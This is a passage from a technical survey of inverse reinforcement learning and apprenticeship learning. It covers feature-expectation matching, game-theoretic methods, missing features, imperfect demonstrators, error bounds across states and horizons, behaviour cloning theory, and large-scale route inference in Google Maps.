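These bounds also require strong conditions. Every candidate policy must give each action some minimum probability, which rules out deterministic experts, and the expert's behaviour must soon stop depending on where it began. Computing the reward exactly also requires knowing the transitions and how often the expert visits each state, though Belomestny and colleagues provide an approximate method for when these are unknown. If the observer knows only that the soft values vary smoothly with the state, the error can shrink much more slowly as data is added. For one degree of smoothness, halving the error bound takes about four times as much data with two state variables and 64 times as much with ten. The lower bound proved by Belomestny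 and colleagues shows that, in the worst case, no method can learn the reward at a faster rate.

All of these guarantees assume that the software finds the best-fitting reward or policy, which it doesn't always do. econirl's *Gridworld navigation* compares several methods on an 8×8 grid, using 500 simulated agents with 20 steps each. One method maximises the likelihood, solving the soft equations in full for every set of weights it tries. Its choice probabilities differed from the true ones by a total variation of 0.0004 on average. For an implementation of maximum causal entropy IRL, the average difference was 0.36, although the two approaches have the same optimum when data are plentiful. That implementation didn't converge in any of its three repetitions, and its policy collapsed in one.

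The optimisation must therefore have caused the gap, since the same data and model allowed a nearly exact copy. The developers blame two of the three reward features, a penalty per step and the distance to the goal, because these are the same for every action in a square and so don't directly affect the choice there. They can still affect it through the squares that come next, as the rewards did in the two rooms. But their true weights were only 0.1 in size, against 10 for reaching the goal, so the agents' choices probably revealed little about them and the search could drift from the true values. Three repetitions from one software project can't show how common such failures are. A neural-network version reported convergence all three times, yet its total variation was 0.40.

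## Matching the expert's performance instead of its actions

A car may not need to copy a good driver's every move to drive as well. Abbeel and Ng point out that repeating an expert driver's path would not work because traffic differs from trip to trip, though a copied policy could still respond to traffic. A stronger reason to give up exact copying is that many of an expert's choices do not affect its reward. In the open three-by-three grid, an agent that broke ties at random agreed with the expert in 75% of squares on average, yet lost no value. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) aim for a policy at least as good as the expert's and accept that it can be very different.

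### Feature expectations

The expert's reward is unknown, so the observer can't check directly whether a policy is as good. Abbeel and Ng's solution assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as being in the right-hand lane or touching another car:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w·φ(s).

Each feature lies between 0 and 1. The observer doesn't know the weights, but assumes that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features:

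μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

With γ = 0.9, a car that always drives in the right-hand lane has a total of 10 for that lane. The weights stay the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the value of a policy, averaged over starting states, is w·μ(π). If the policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

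The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because ‖w‖, the length of w, is at most 1. This holds for every allowed w, so a learner that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's value without finding out what the expert wants.

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that this approach implicitly assumes the observer knows the right scale for each feature. If the observer records a distance in kilometres but the expert's reward uses metres, the true weight and the possible loss are both 1,000 times larger than they appear.

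### How the algorithm finds a policy

Abbeel and Ng's max-margin version builds up a set of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the set by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the set and return to step 2.

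Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it looks for a reward that explains why the expert's behaviour is better than that of the policies found so far. When the algorithm stops, no allowed weights make the expert more than ε better than every policy in the set. So under the true weights, at least one policy in the set is at most ε worse than the expert. Which policy that is depends on the true weights, so the algorithm has to return the whole set.

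An engineer can then examine the policies and choose one. A standard result in geometry reduces the number to examine to k + 1. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. It sets the probabilities of the draw to bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's.

The projection version is simpler. It keeps a running average μ̄ of the feature expectations found so far and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the next weights, which rewards the features that the average has too little of. It then moves μ̄ along the line towards the new policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point nearest to μ_E. Both versions finish within a number of rounds proportional to k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1−γ)ε)).

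Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, show that the projection version is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a general optimisation method from 1956. They also explain why the method returns a mixture of policies. The feature expectations that policies can achieve form a many-sided solid, whose corners belong to policies that always take the same action in a given state. The planner returns one of these policies in each round, but the expert's feature expectations may lie between the corners. They also speed up the method by letting it remove weight from earlier policies that no longer help, so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε).

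### An expert who alternates lanes

Suppose a road has two lanes, and a car starts in either with equal probability. At each step the driver chooses the lane for the next step, and the expert always changes lanes. Two features record which lane the car is in. With γ = 0.9, the expert's feature expectation is 5 for each lane.

The projection version might start with a policy that moves to the left lane and stays there. Its totals are 9.5 for the left lane and 0.5 for the right, because half the runs spend their first step on the right. The next weights are −4.5 for the left lane and 4.5 for the right, so the planner returns the policy that keeps right, with totals of 0.5 and 9.5. The expert's totals of 5 and 5 are halfway between those of the two policies, so the algorithm stops with an exact match.

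The resulting mixture chooses a lane by coin toss at the start of each trip and stays in it. It has exactly the expert's value under any reward that depends only on the lane, but it changes lanes at most once, while the expert changes lanes at every step. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes feature matching as ambiguous for this reason.

Neither reward from this run would help a new agent imitate the expert. An agent trained on the weights −4.5 and 4.5 stays in the right lane. The final difference μ_E − μ̄ is zero for both lanes, so using it as the reward makes every policy equally good. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

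Syed and colleagues show how to turn any mixture into a single policy with the same value. If the mixture uses policy j with probability λ_j, and x_j(s,a) is that policy's occupancy, the single policy takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = Σ_j λ_j x_j(s,a) / Σ_b Σ_j λ_j x_j(s,b),

where b runs over all the actions. In the example, the mixture's occupancy in the left lane is 4.75 for staying and 0.25 for changing, and the same holds on the right. The single policy therefore stays in its lane 95% of the time. It still matches the expert's totals exactly, but in each state it takes the expert's action only 5% of the time.

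With more detailed features, matching the expert's performance can require matching its actions. Abbeel and Ng's method also accepts features of actions, so an engineer could add one that counts lane changes. The expert's total for this feature is 10 and the mixture's is 0.5. Only a driver who changes lanes at every step can reach 10, so matching this total requires copying the expert exactly. If every pair of state and action has its own feature, feature expectations are the same as occupancies. A mixture that matches them perfectly, once converted into a single policy, then reproduces the expert's policy in every state the expert visits.

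### The data bound and the 2004 tests

In practice the observer estimates the expert's feature expectations from m recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner's value is within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The proof requires every feature's average to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). It bounds the chance of a larger error for each feature and adds up these bounds.

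With 64 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 128/0.0001, or 1.28 million, and the logarithm is 7.85. The bound therefore requires about ten million runs. An error of 1 is a fairly strict target, because it is 1% of the largest possible value, 100. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire later removed the factor k outside the logarithm, which reduces the requirement to about 1.4 million runs if other errors are negligible. They believe the reduction also applies to the projection version.

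Abbeel and Ng's tests used far less data. The first used a 128×128 grid where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16×16 squares and assigned one feature to each. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and the expert followed the optimal policy. When the algorithm was given the expert's exact feature expectations, both versions approached them at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

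Abbeel and Ng then compared their algorithm with three simpler ways of copying the expert, varying the number of recorded runs up to 100,000. One repeated the expert's action in any square where the expert had been recorded and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, which was too crude to match the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm approached that performance with only a few runs, far fewer than the others needed, and with fewer still when they specified which regions carried rewards.

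This comparison somewhat overstates the algorithm's performance, because the score was the value of the best policy in the returned set. An engineer wouldn't know the true reward, which is needed to identify that policy with certainty. The test also measured only value, so it provides no evidence about how often the learner chose the expert's action.

The second test was a simulated highway on which the car always moved faster than the traffic. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The 15 features recorded the car's position across the road and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy for each style by inspection and judged that every one reproduced its style.

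The table gives the share of time that the demonstrator and the learned policy spent in collisions and in each lane, leaving out time off the road.

| Style | Driver | Collisions | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nice | Demonstrator | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% |
| Nice | Learned policy | 0.01% | 9% | 23% | 60% |
| Nasty | Demonstrator | 12% | 6% | 47% | 47% |
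| Nasty | Learned policy | 13% | 10% | 32% | 58% |

The nasty policy hit cars about as often as the demonstrator but spent much less time in the middle lane. Whether this is a good match depends on whether we judge it by collisions or by lane use.

### When the features miss something

The guarantee assumes that the features capture everything the expert's reward depends on. If the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to e in any state, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the lost value grows in proportion to e. Syed and Schapire bound the extra loss at 2e/(1−γ), because the error can shift both the learner's and the expert's reward by e at every step. With γ = 0.99, omitting something worth 0.01 per step can add 2 to the total loss.

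Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give an example where the omission does as much harm as possible. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent starts in a random one. The expert goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner has a single feature, which records whether the agent is in the centre cell. An agent that goes left and moves back and forth between the first two cells passes through the centre exactly as often, so the learner can't distinguish its policy from the expert's. With γ = 0.9, the expert's policy has a value of about 6.2 and the reverse policy has a value of about −6.2.

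Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the "teaching risk". They scale the true weights to length 1, and the teaching risk is the length of the part that the learner's features don't capture. In the example it is 1, the highest possible value, because the one cell the learner can recognise has no reward. If the learner matches all the totals it can observe, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the largest distance between any two policies' feature expectations.

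More demonstrations wouldn't reduce this risk, but better features would. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher tell the learner about the features that reduce the risk most. This requires the teacher to know which features the learner is missing, although a learner can sometimes detect that its features are inadequate. The robot in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) estimates its confidence in its features and asks a person to teach it a new one if that confidence falls below a threshold.

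A learner may also lack an ability that the expert has. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from every policy the learner has tried, so the algorithm may reward it heavily. The learner could then chase stars and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

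### When the expert makes mistakes

Copying an expert exactly preserves its mistakes, and so does matching its feature expectations. Syed and Schapire observe that Abbeel and Ng's bound is two-sided, so it guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". According to Arbital, the method also reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration.

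Syed and Schapire's alternative uses one more piece of knowledge, which is whether each feature is good or bad. After reversing the sign of the bad features, the engineer can assume that the weights are all zero or more and add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy, or mixture of policies, with the largest guaranteed lead over the expert:

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E].

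This is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy perform worst relative to the expert. The learner could always match the expert and get zero, so v* is never negative. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive, and the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

The algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then raises the weights of features on which this policy does badly compared with the expert, lowers the others, and repeats. At the end it mixes all the policies in equal proportions. The number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

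Syed and Schapire compared the two approaches in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and didn't care about collisions, and a "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
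| Projection, learning from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method, learning from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, learning from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method, learning from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection version matched both experts on every measure, including their faults. The game method outperformed both, but in the second case it got the same results without any demonstrations. The improvement came from the engineer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the engineer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

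Syed and colleagues later solved the same game as a single linear program over occupancies, which gives one policy instead of a mixture. On a 128×128 grid, the linear program took 80 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest version of the earlier method. But it improved less on a poor expert. With a fast but careless driver as the expert and true weights drawn at random, the expert's value averaged 8.25, the linear program's 8.84 and the earlier method's 9.83.

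Poor demonstrations can also reveal information that good ones don't. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, describe a 16×16 grid in which even rows are better than odd ones, but the optimal policy doesn't reveal this. They used ranked demonstrations of four different qualities and looked for a reward that separated the ranks as widely as possible. The resulting policy avoided odd rows and performed at least 20% better than the policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which ignored the difference between odd and even rows. Both methods had a feature for every square, so missing features can't explain the gap.

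Kim and colleagues (May 2026) ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible value, rather than a ranking or an optimal demonstrator. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards. If the limits are correct and the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the truly optimal policy is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator comes close to it.

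The test used 20×20 grids with 20 portals that carry an agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The error was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the average error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the demonstrators' combined behaviour, including their mistakes.

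In a second test, five demonstrators answered arithmetic problems, each able to use only one of five tools. A language model trained with Kim and colleagues' method preferred the fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method.

With an error of 0.043, another policy still scores higher than the optimal one under the inferred reward on some grids, and an exact planner would choose that policy. The method also depends on limits that an engineer may not know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them gradually while checking the results.

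### What equal averages can hide

Critics of performance matching can object that two policies with equal value under the assumed features may differ in ways people care about. Suppose the expert who alternates lanes is driving a gritting lorry and wants to salt both. The mixture grits only one lane each night and leaves the other icy, yet its feature expectations match the expert's exactly. Adding the feature for lane changes solves this, but only if the engineer realises that lane changes matter.

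An agent can match the expert's average for every feature of the current state and action and still behave differently. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give a three-step example in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. The agent first moves at random to one of two states, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Both lead to the same final state, where the agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0. The expert chooses 0 if it has already received 1, and chooses 1 otherwise, so its total is always 1. An agent that chooses at random with equal probability in the final state visits every state and takes every action as often as the expert, and its average total is also 1. But its total is 0 on a quarter of its runs and 2 on another quarter.

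A cautious expert, such as an investor, may act mainly to avoid runs that earn nothing. No policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce this behaviour. The learner has to track how much reward it has collected by adding that total to the state.

Lazzati and Metelli match the expert's performance with a method that copies how often the expert takes each action, given the state and the reward collected so far. The method assumes that the observer knows the expert's reward. They tested it on 50 small random problems with experts whose choices depended on the past, and measured the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of total reward. With 10,000 recorded runs, their method's average distance was 0.005. Ordinary behavioural cloning and a method that matches occupancies both levelled off at 0.068. When the experts' choices depended only on the current state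 and time step, ordinary cloning did best, with a distance of 0.003.

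## How errors grow with states, features and horizon

Most of the examples so far fit on a small grid. A larger task can have more states, more reward features, a longer horizon (more steps that count), more random transitions or a more complicated layout. These changes cause different kinds of error.

| What increases | What it mainly threatens |
| --- | --- |
| Number of states | Actions in states missing from the recordings |
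| Number of reward features | Value, because small errors in the weights add up |
| Horizon | Actions that are only slightly better than the alternatives |
| Randomness of transitions | Whole runs, and actions in states that only rare accidents lead to |
| Complexity of the layout | Actions at ties, and value where the agent can't undo a wrong turn |

### From a wrong reward to a wrong action

Suppose an inferred reward R̂ differs from the true reward R by at most ε for every state and action, and the expert is optimal under R. Any fixed policy then has nearly the same value under both rewards. The first step contributes a difference of at most ε, the second at most γε, and so on, so the totals differ by at most

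ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

The optimal action values, Q* under R and Q̂* under R̂, also differ by at most ε/(1−γ). A policy that achieves Q* under R has a value of at least Q* − ε/(1−γ) under R̂, and the optimal policy under R̂ does at least as well. Swapping R and R̂ gives the bound in the other direction.

At worst, the expert's action a looks ε/(1−γ) worse than it is and an alternative b looks ε/(1−γ) better, so

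Q̂*(s,a) − Q̂*(s,b) ≥ Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) − 2ε/(1−γ).

If the action gap in a state exceeds 2ε/(1−γ), the expert's action is still the best under R̂, so an exact planner will choose it. If the gap is smaller, the planner may choose a different action.

The retrained policy also loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in value. Switching from R to R̂ lowers the value of the expert's policy by at most ε/(1−γ). The retrained policy is at least as good as the expert's under R̂, and switching back to R lowers its value by at most another ε/(1−γ).

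With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.2 for γ = 0.9 and 2 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible values are 10 and 100, so the possible loss is 2% of the maximum in both cases. But the longer task makes it harder to guarantee that the learner matches the expert's individual choices. A mistake that reduces the immediate reward by 1 and has no later consequences has an action gap of 1 whatever the discount factor. The bound rules out this mistake at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99.

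Reward differences that don't affect the policy should not count toward ε. For example, the shaped rewards in the four-square grid differ from the true ones by as much as 1 but have the same action gaps. The relevant ε is the smallest one that rescaling and shaping can achieve, measured on the scale of the true reward.

The layout also affects how far errors accumulate. The threshold of 2ε/(1−γ) covers even two actions whose routes never meet. If all routes from both actions meet in the same square after exactly k steps, the rewards beyond that square cancel, and the threshold falls to 2ε(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). For routes that meet after three steps, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.06 instead of 2. A wall that keeps two routes apart for longer therefore makes the choice between them more sensitive to errors, but an obstacle can also help by removing ties, as in the three-by-three grid.

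Tiny errors can cause the failure in the 100-cell corridor, where the learner turned back in cell 60. Suppose the inferred rewards are each 0.0051 too high for going left from cell 60 and right from cell 59, and each 0.0051 too low for going right from cell 60 and every later cell. With γ = 0.99, moving back and forth between cells 59 and 60 forever appears to be worth 0.51, while walking from cell 60 to the goal appears to be worth slightly less than 0.50, so the retrained agent turns back.

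The bound is very conservative in this example. The action gap in cell 60 is 0.013, so the bound guarantees the right choice only if ε is below 0.00007. The smallest error that can change the choice is roughly 0.005, about 75 times larger, because a step to the left is easy to undo.

Errors in the transition probabilities can do more harm than errors in the reward. If the probabilities for each action are off by at most τ in total variation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the action values can shift by up to γτ/(1−γ)². With τ = 0.01, this is 0.9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99, where the possible values range from 0 to 100. Deterministic transitions avoid most of this problem because observing a move once shows where it leads. With random transitions, the errors may cancel if the planner uses the same wrong probabilities as the observer, because the observer chose the reward to make the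 expert's actions best under those probabilities. The errors don't cancel this way if the new agent learns in the real environment.

### States missing from the recordings

The bound assumes a small error in every state, which is hard to achieve in states where the observer has never seen the expert act. If each recorded choice comes from a state drawn at random, with all S states equally likely, the share of states not yet seen after N choices is about e^(−N/S). That is 37% when there are as many choices as states, and 0.7% when there are five times as many. With 10,000 states, about 67 would remain unseen after 50,000 recorded choices, and seeing every state would take about 98,000 choices on average. Real experts visit some states far more often than others, so seeing every state takes even more choices.

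If the expert is deterministic, an observer who can ask about any state would need only one question per state. In the worst case, no method can recover the feasible reward set accurately with fewer. Lazzati and colleagues therefore concluded that no method can estimate the set efficiently when the state space is large. Their proof uses a one-step task with S states and two actions. The first action has reward w and the second has reward 0, with the same w in every state, so the observer has only one number to find.

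If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any w of zero or more explains its behaviour. If it takes the second action in just one state, w must be zero, because that state rules out a positive w and the others rule out a negative one. An observer who has checked all but one state can't tell these cases apart, and their feasible sets differ by a fixed amount. The same lower bound holds for experts who fall short of the best possible value by a known amount.

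This result is about recovering the whole feasible set. A less accurate answer can reproduce more of the policy. Suppose there are 1,000 states and the expert takes the second action in only one of them. The correct answer, w = 0, makes both actions equally good everywhere, so an agent that breaks ties at random matches the expert in half the states on average. If an observer misses the exception and chooses w = 1, the resulting agent matches the expert in 999 states. That agent also loses no value, because the true reward must be zero if the expert is optimal.

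Unvisited states matter less if the new agent starts where the expert did and faces the same transitions. But the observer also needs to know what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that if the observer has only recordings of a deterministic expert, any reward certain to explain the expert must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as every untried action. Otherwise, an untried action with a higher immediate reward might lead to the same state as the expert's action, which would make the expert's choice a mistake.

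When someone goes to the dentist instead of staying at home, the natural explanation is that staying at home is more pleasant that day but leads to toothache. An observer who doesn't know where staying at home leads can't safely infer this, and must assign the dentist at least as high a reward that day as staying at home. This restriction makes the method much more like behavioural cloning. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli show that it disappears if the observer knows the consequences of the untried action and they differ from those of the expert's action. Recordings of someone who explores more widely can supply this knowledge, even if that person isn't an expert.

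Random transitions make coverage harder because the expert reaches some states only after rare accidents. If an expert driver skids in one run out of a thousand, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one recovery. Starting some demonstrations in a skid would take far fewer runs.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose such starting points. The total loss of value stays below a limit L if every choice loses less than L(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, it's enough for each choice to be within 0.01 of the best. The method estimates which of the new agent's choices are best, close enough or too far from the best, and starts the next demonstration where the expected information about this is greatest. The paper proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations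 needed, even if the expert sometimes makes mistakes.

Methods of this kind can go wrong when several actions are equally good. Bajgar and colleagues describe an earlier method that starts demonstrations where the expert's next actions are hardest to predict. Their test grid has a "jail" that the agent can't leave and where all actions are equally good. The expert's choices there remain unpredictable however often the observer sees them, so the earlier method can keep starting demonstrations in the jail forever.

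### What shared features change

If the reward depends on features that many states share, such as road type, one choice by the expert can provide evidence about the reward in all of those states, including ones the expert never visited. The observer then has to estimate one weight per feature instead of a reward for every state. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of recorded runs, for example, depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

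Features don't help in the proof about the feasible set because the expert there can depart from its usual action in any state, however similar the states look. They do help when the observer aims for a looser match. With the graded test of Lazzati and colleagues, the number of samples needed to learn the transitions generally grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, it grows with the square of d instead, but the bound then grows with the fifth power of the number of steps in the horizon rather than the third.

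A similar result holds for an agent that learns by trial and error. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, give an algorithm for problems with linear features. To get within L of the best possible value, it needs a number of interactions of the order of

(H³d³ + H^3.5 d log A)/L²,

where H = 1/(1−γ) and A is the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear and can even be infinite. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes H ten times larger, which multiplies the bound by at least 1,000 if L stays the same.

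These results are about value, but the number of features still affects individual actions through ε. If there are 64 features between 0 and 1 and each weight is off by 0.001, the reward in a state can be off by 0.064. At γ = 0.99, the bound then guarantees that a choice stays the same only if its action gap is above 12.8. Errors in different weights often partly cancel, but an error in one important weight affects every state with that feature.

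### Planning over a shorter horizon

Since a longer horizon magnifies errors, an observer may do better by assuming the expert looks less far ahead than it does. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) call the discount factor used in learning the "effective discount factor", and their method selects it along with the reward.

Their analysis balances two sources of error. With few recordings, a longer horizon gives the method more ways to fit the data, so it's more likely to fit accidents of what the observer happened to see. But a planner that looks less far ahead than the expert may miss distant rewards. Let γ₀ be the expert's discount factor, γ̂ the effective one, N the number of recorded state-action pairs and R_max the largest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of value is at most

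(2R_max/(1−γ̂)²) √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + (γ₀−γ̂)R_max/((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)),

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| the number of policies the method might produce with γ̂. The part with the square root shrinks as recordings accumulate and grows with γ̂. The rest is the cost of short-sightedness, which falls to zero when γ̂ = γ₀.

Xu and colleagues argue that |Π| also increases with γ̂, from one policy when γ̂ = 0 to almost every possible policy as γ̂ approaches 1. The claim holds only with a restriction such as the one in their proofs, which fixes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Without a restriction, the copying reward could make any policy optimal at any discount factor.

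The bound shows why there may be a trade-off, but it is too loose to determine the best discount factor. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the term for short-sightedness alone is 90R_max, while no policy can collect more than 100R_max.

The experiments are more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues adapted Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum entropy IRL, and tested both on four kinds of grid with γ₀ = 0.99. The simplest kind had 10×10 squares and four goals, and a harder kind had 15×15 squares and six goals. The other two had more complicated rewards that depended on nearby objects. They used ten random grids of each kind and counted the states in each grid where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's.

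An effective discount factor below 0.99 gave the fewest wrong actions on all four kinds of grid, for both methods and every amount of data. To choose a factor without knowing the expert's full policy, Xu and colleagues learned a reward from 80% of the recorded choices for each of 20 factors, and kept the one whose reward best predicted the remaining 20%. This did almost as well as choosing the factor by comparing the learned policy with the expert's in every state.

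For the linear program, the best discount factor was high with very few recordings, fell with a moderate number and rose again with more. Xu and colleagues explain that when most states are missing from the recordings, looking further ahead helps the method guess what the expert would do in those states, which outweighs the risk of fitting chance patterns.

With plentiful data, the linear program reproduced the expert's actions well even with a very short horizon, because it could match each recorded choice almost separately. Maximum entropy IRL did not reproduce them well, because its reward was a weighted sum of state features and couldn't represent every choice precisely.

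### Cloning on long tasks

A common argument for inferring a reward is that a clone's errors build up over a long task. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, never recovers, and gets a reward of 1 for every step before its first mistake. On average, it loses about 5 of a possible 100 over 100 steps, and 368 of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 steps. A task ten times longer makes the loss about 75 times larger, close to the hundredfold increase that the usual worst-case analysis allows.

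*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this analysis is too pessimistic when the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The paper studies behavior cloning that selects, from a set of candidates, the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, and it assumes that the set includes the expert's policy.

Errors need not grow with the length of a run. Suppose the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, and the clone picks a candidate that agrees with every recorded action. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a share q of runs has a probability of (1−q)ⁿ of agreeing with all n recorded runs. With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, there is at least a 95% chance that every candidate that agrees with all the recordings departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of runs. This bound is the same for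 runs of any length. If a whole run is worth at most 1, the clone then loses at most 0.017 per run on average.

For deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues derive the following upper bounds on the clone's loss, leaving out constants. H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, and the complexity c is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. When the clone learns each step separately, c is instead the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for a single step.

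| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole run worth at most 1 | c/n | Hc/n |
| Each step worth up to 1 | Hc/n | H²c/n |

Experts whose actions are partly random are harder to imitate than deterministic ones. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the loss can grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case, but it grows only in proportion to the horizon if the agent can recover from mistakes.

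The number of states can still matter through c. A clone that stores one of four actions for each of 10,000 states has 4^10,000 candidate policies. By the argument for deterministic candidates, it would need over 800,000 runs for the same guarantee of 1.7%. A clone with fewer parameters needs fewer runs, but only if it can still represent the expert's policy.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task and scaling the reward so that a run was always worth the same. The clone's loss didn't grow with length for the robot, and it fell slightly for the game. The loss was also largely independent of length when they trained models to imitate generated text, though those results were less clear.

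They compared cloning with methods that keep asking the expert for corrections, not with IRL, so the results don't show whether cloning or IRL works better on long tasks. The results do weaken the claim that a clone's errors must grow with the square of the horizon. IRL has its own difficulty with long tasks, because the choice in one state depends on rewards many steps away. In the 100-cell corridor, a clone that has seen one complete run moves right in every cell, while a planner whose rewards are off by 0.0051 may turn back in cell 60.

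The number of recordings each method needs depends on whether the expert's policy or reward is simpler, as with the 1/n rate of maximum entropy IRL. In route planning, the reward is much simpler because a planner can use the same road preferences for every destination, while a clone must learn what drivers do at each junction for each destination. With 1,000 junctions and four exits at each, a table of rewards has 4,000 entries, while a table of policies for every destination has four million.

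### Two hundred million road segments

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred rewards on a worldwide road network, using an MDP with about 200 million states. Each state was a road segment and each action a turn onto the next one, with deterministic transitions. They trained the method on 110 million trips that people had made while using navigation and tested it on another 10 million. They divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each, which took a total of 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many machines.

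The test is close to the one that matters for a retrained policy. A planner used the learned reward to find the best route between the start and destination of each trip. The route counted as correct only if every segment matched the route the person had taken. A second measure, overlap, was the number of segments the two routes shared divided by the number in either route.

| Area | Reward used by the planner | Exact match | Overlap |
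| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| World | Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| World | Inferred | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Nine cities | Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Nine cities | Inferred, weighted features | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Nine cities | Inferred, neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| Nine cities | Inferred, separate adjustment for each segment | 49.3% | 71.0% |
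| Nine cities | Inferred, network and adjustments together | 50.3% | 70.9% |

These figures are for driving. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in the nine cities, the exact match rate rose from 44.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 55.6% with the best inferred reward.

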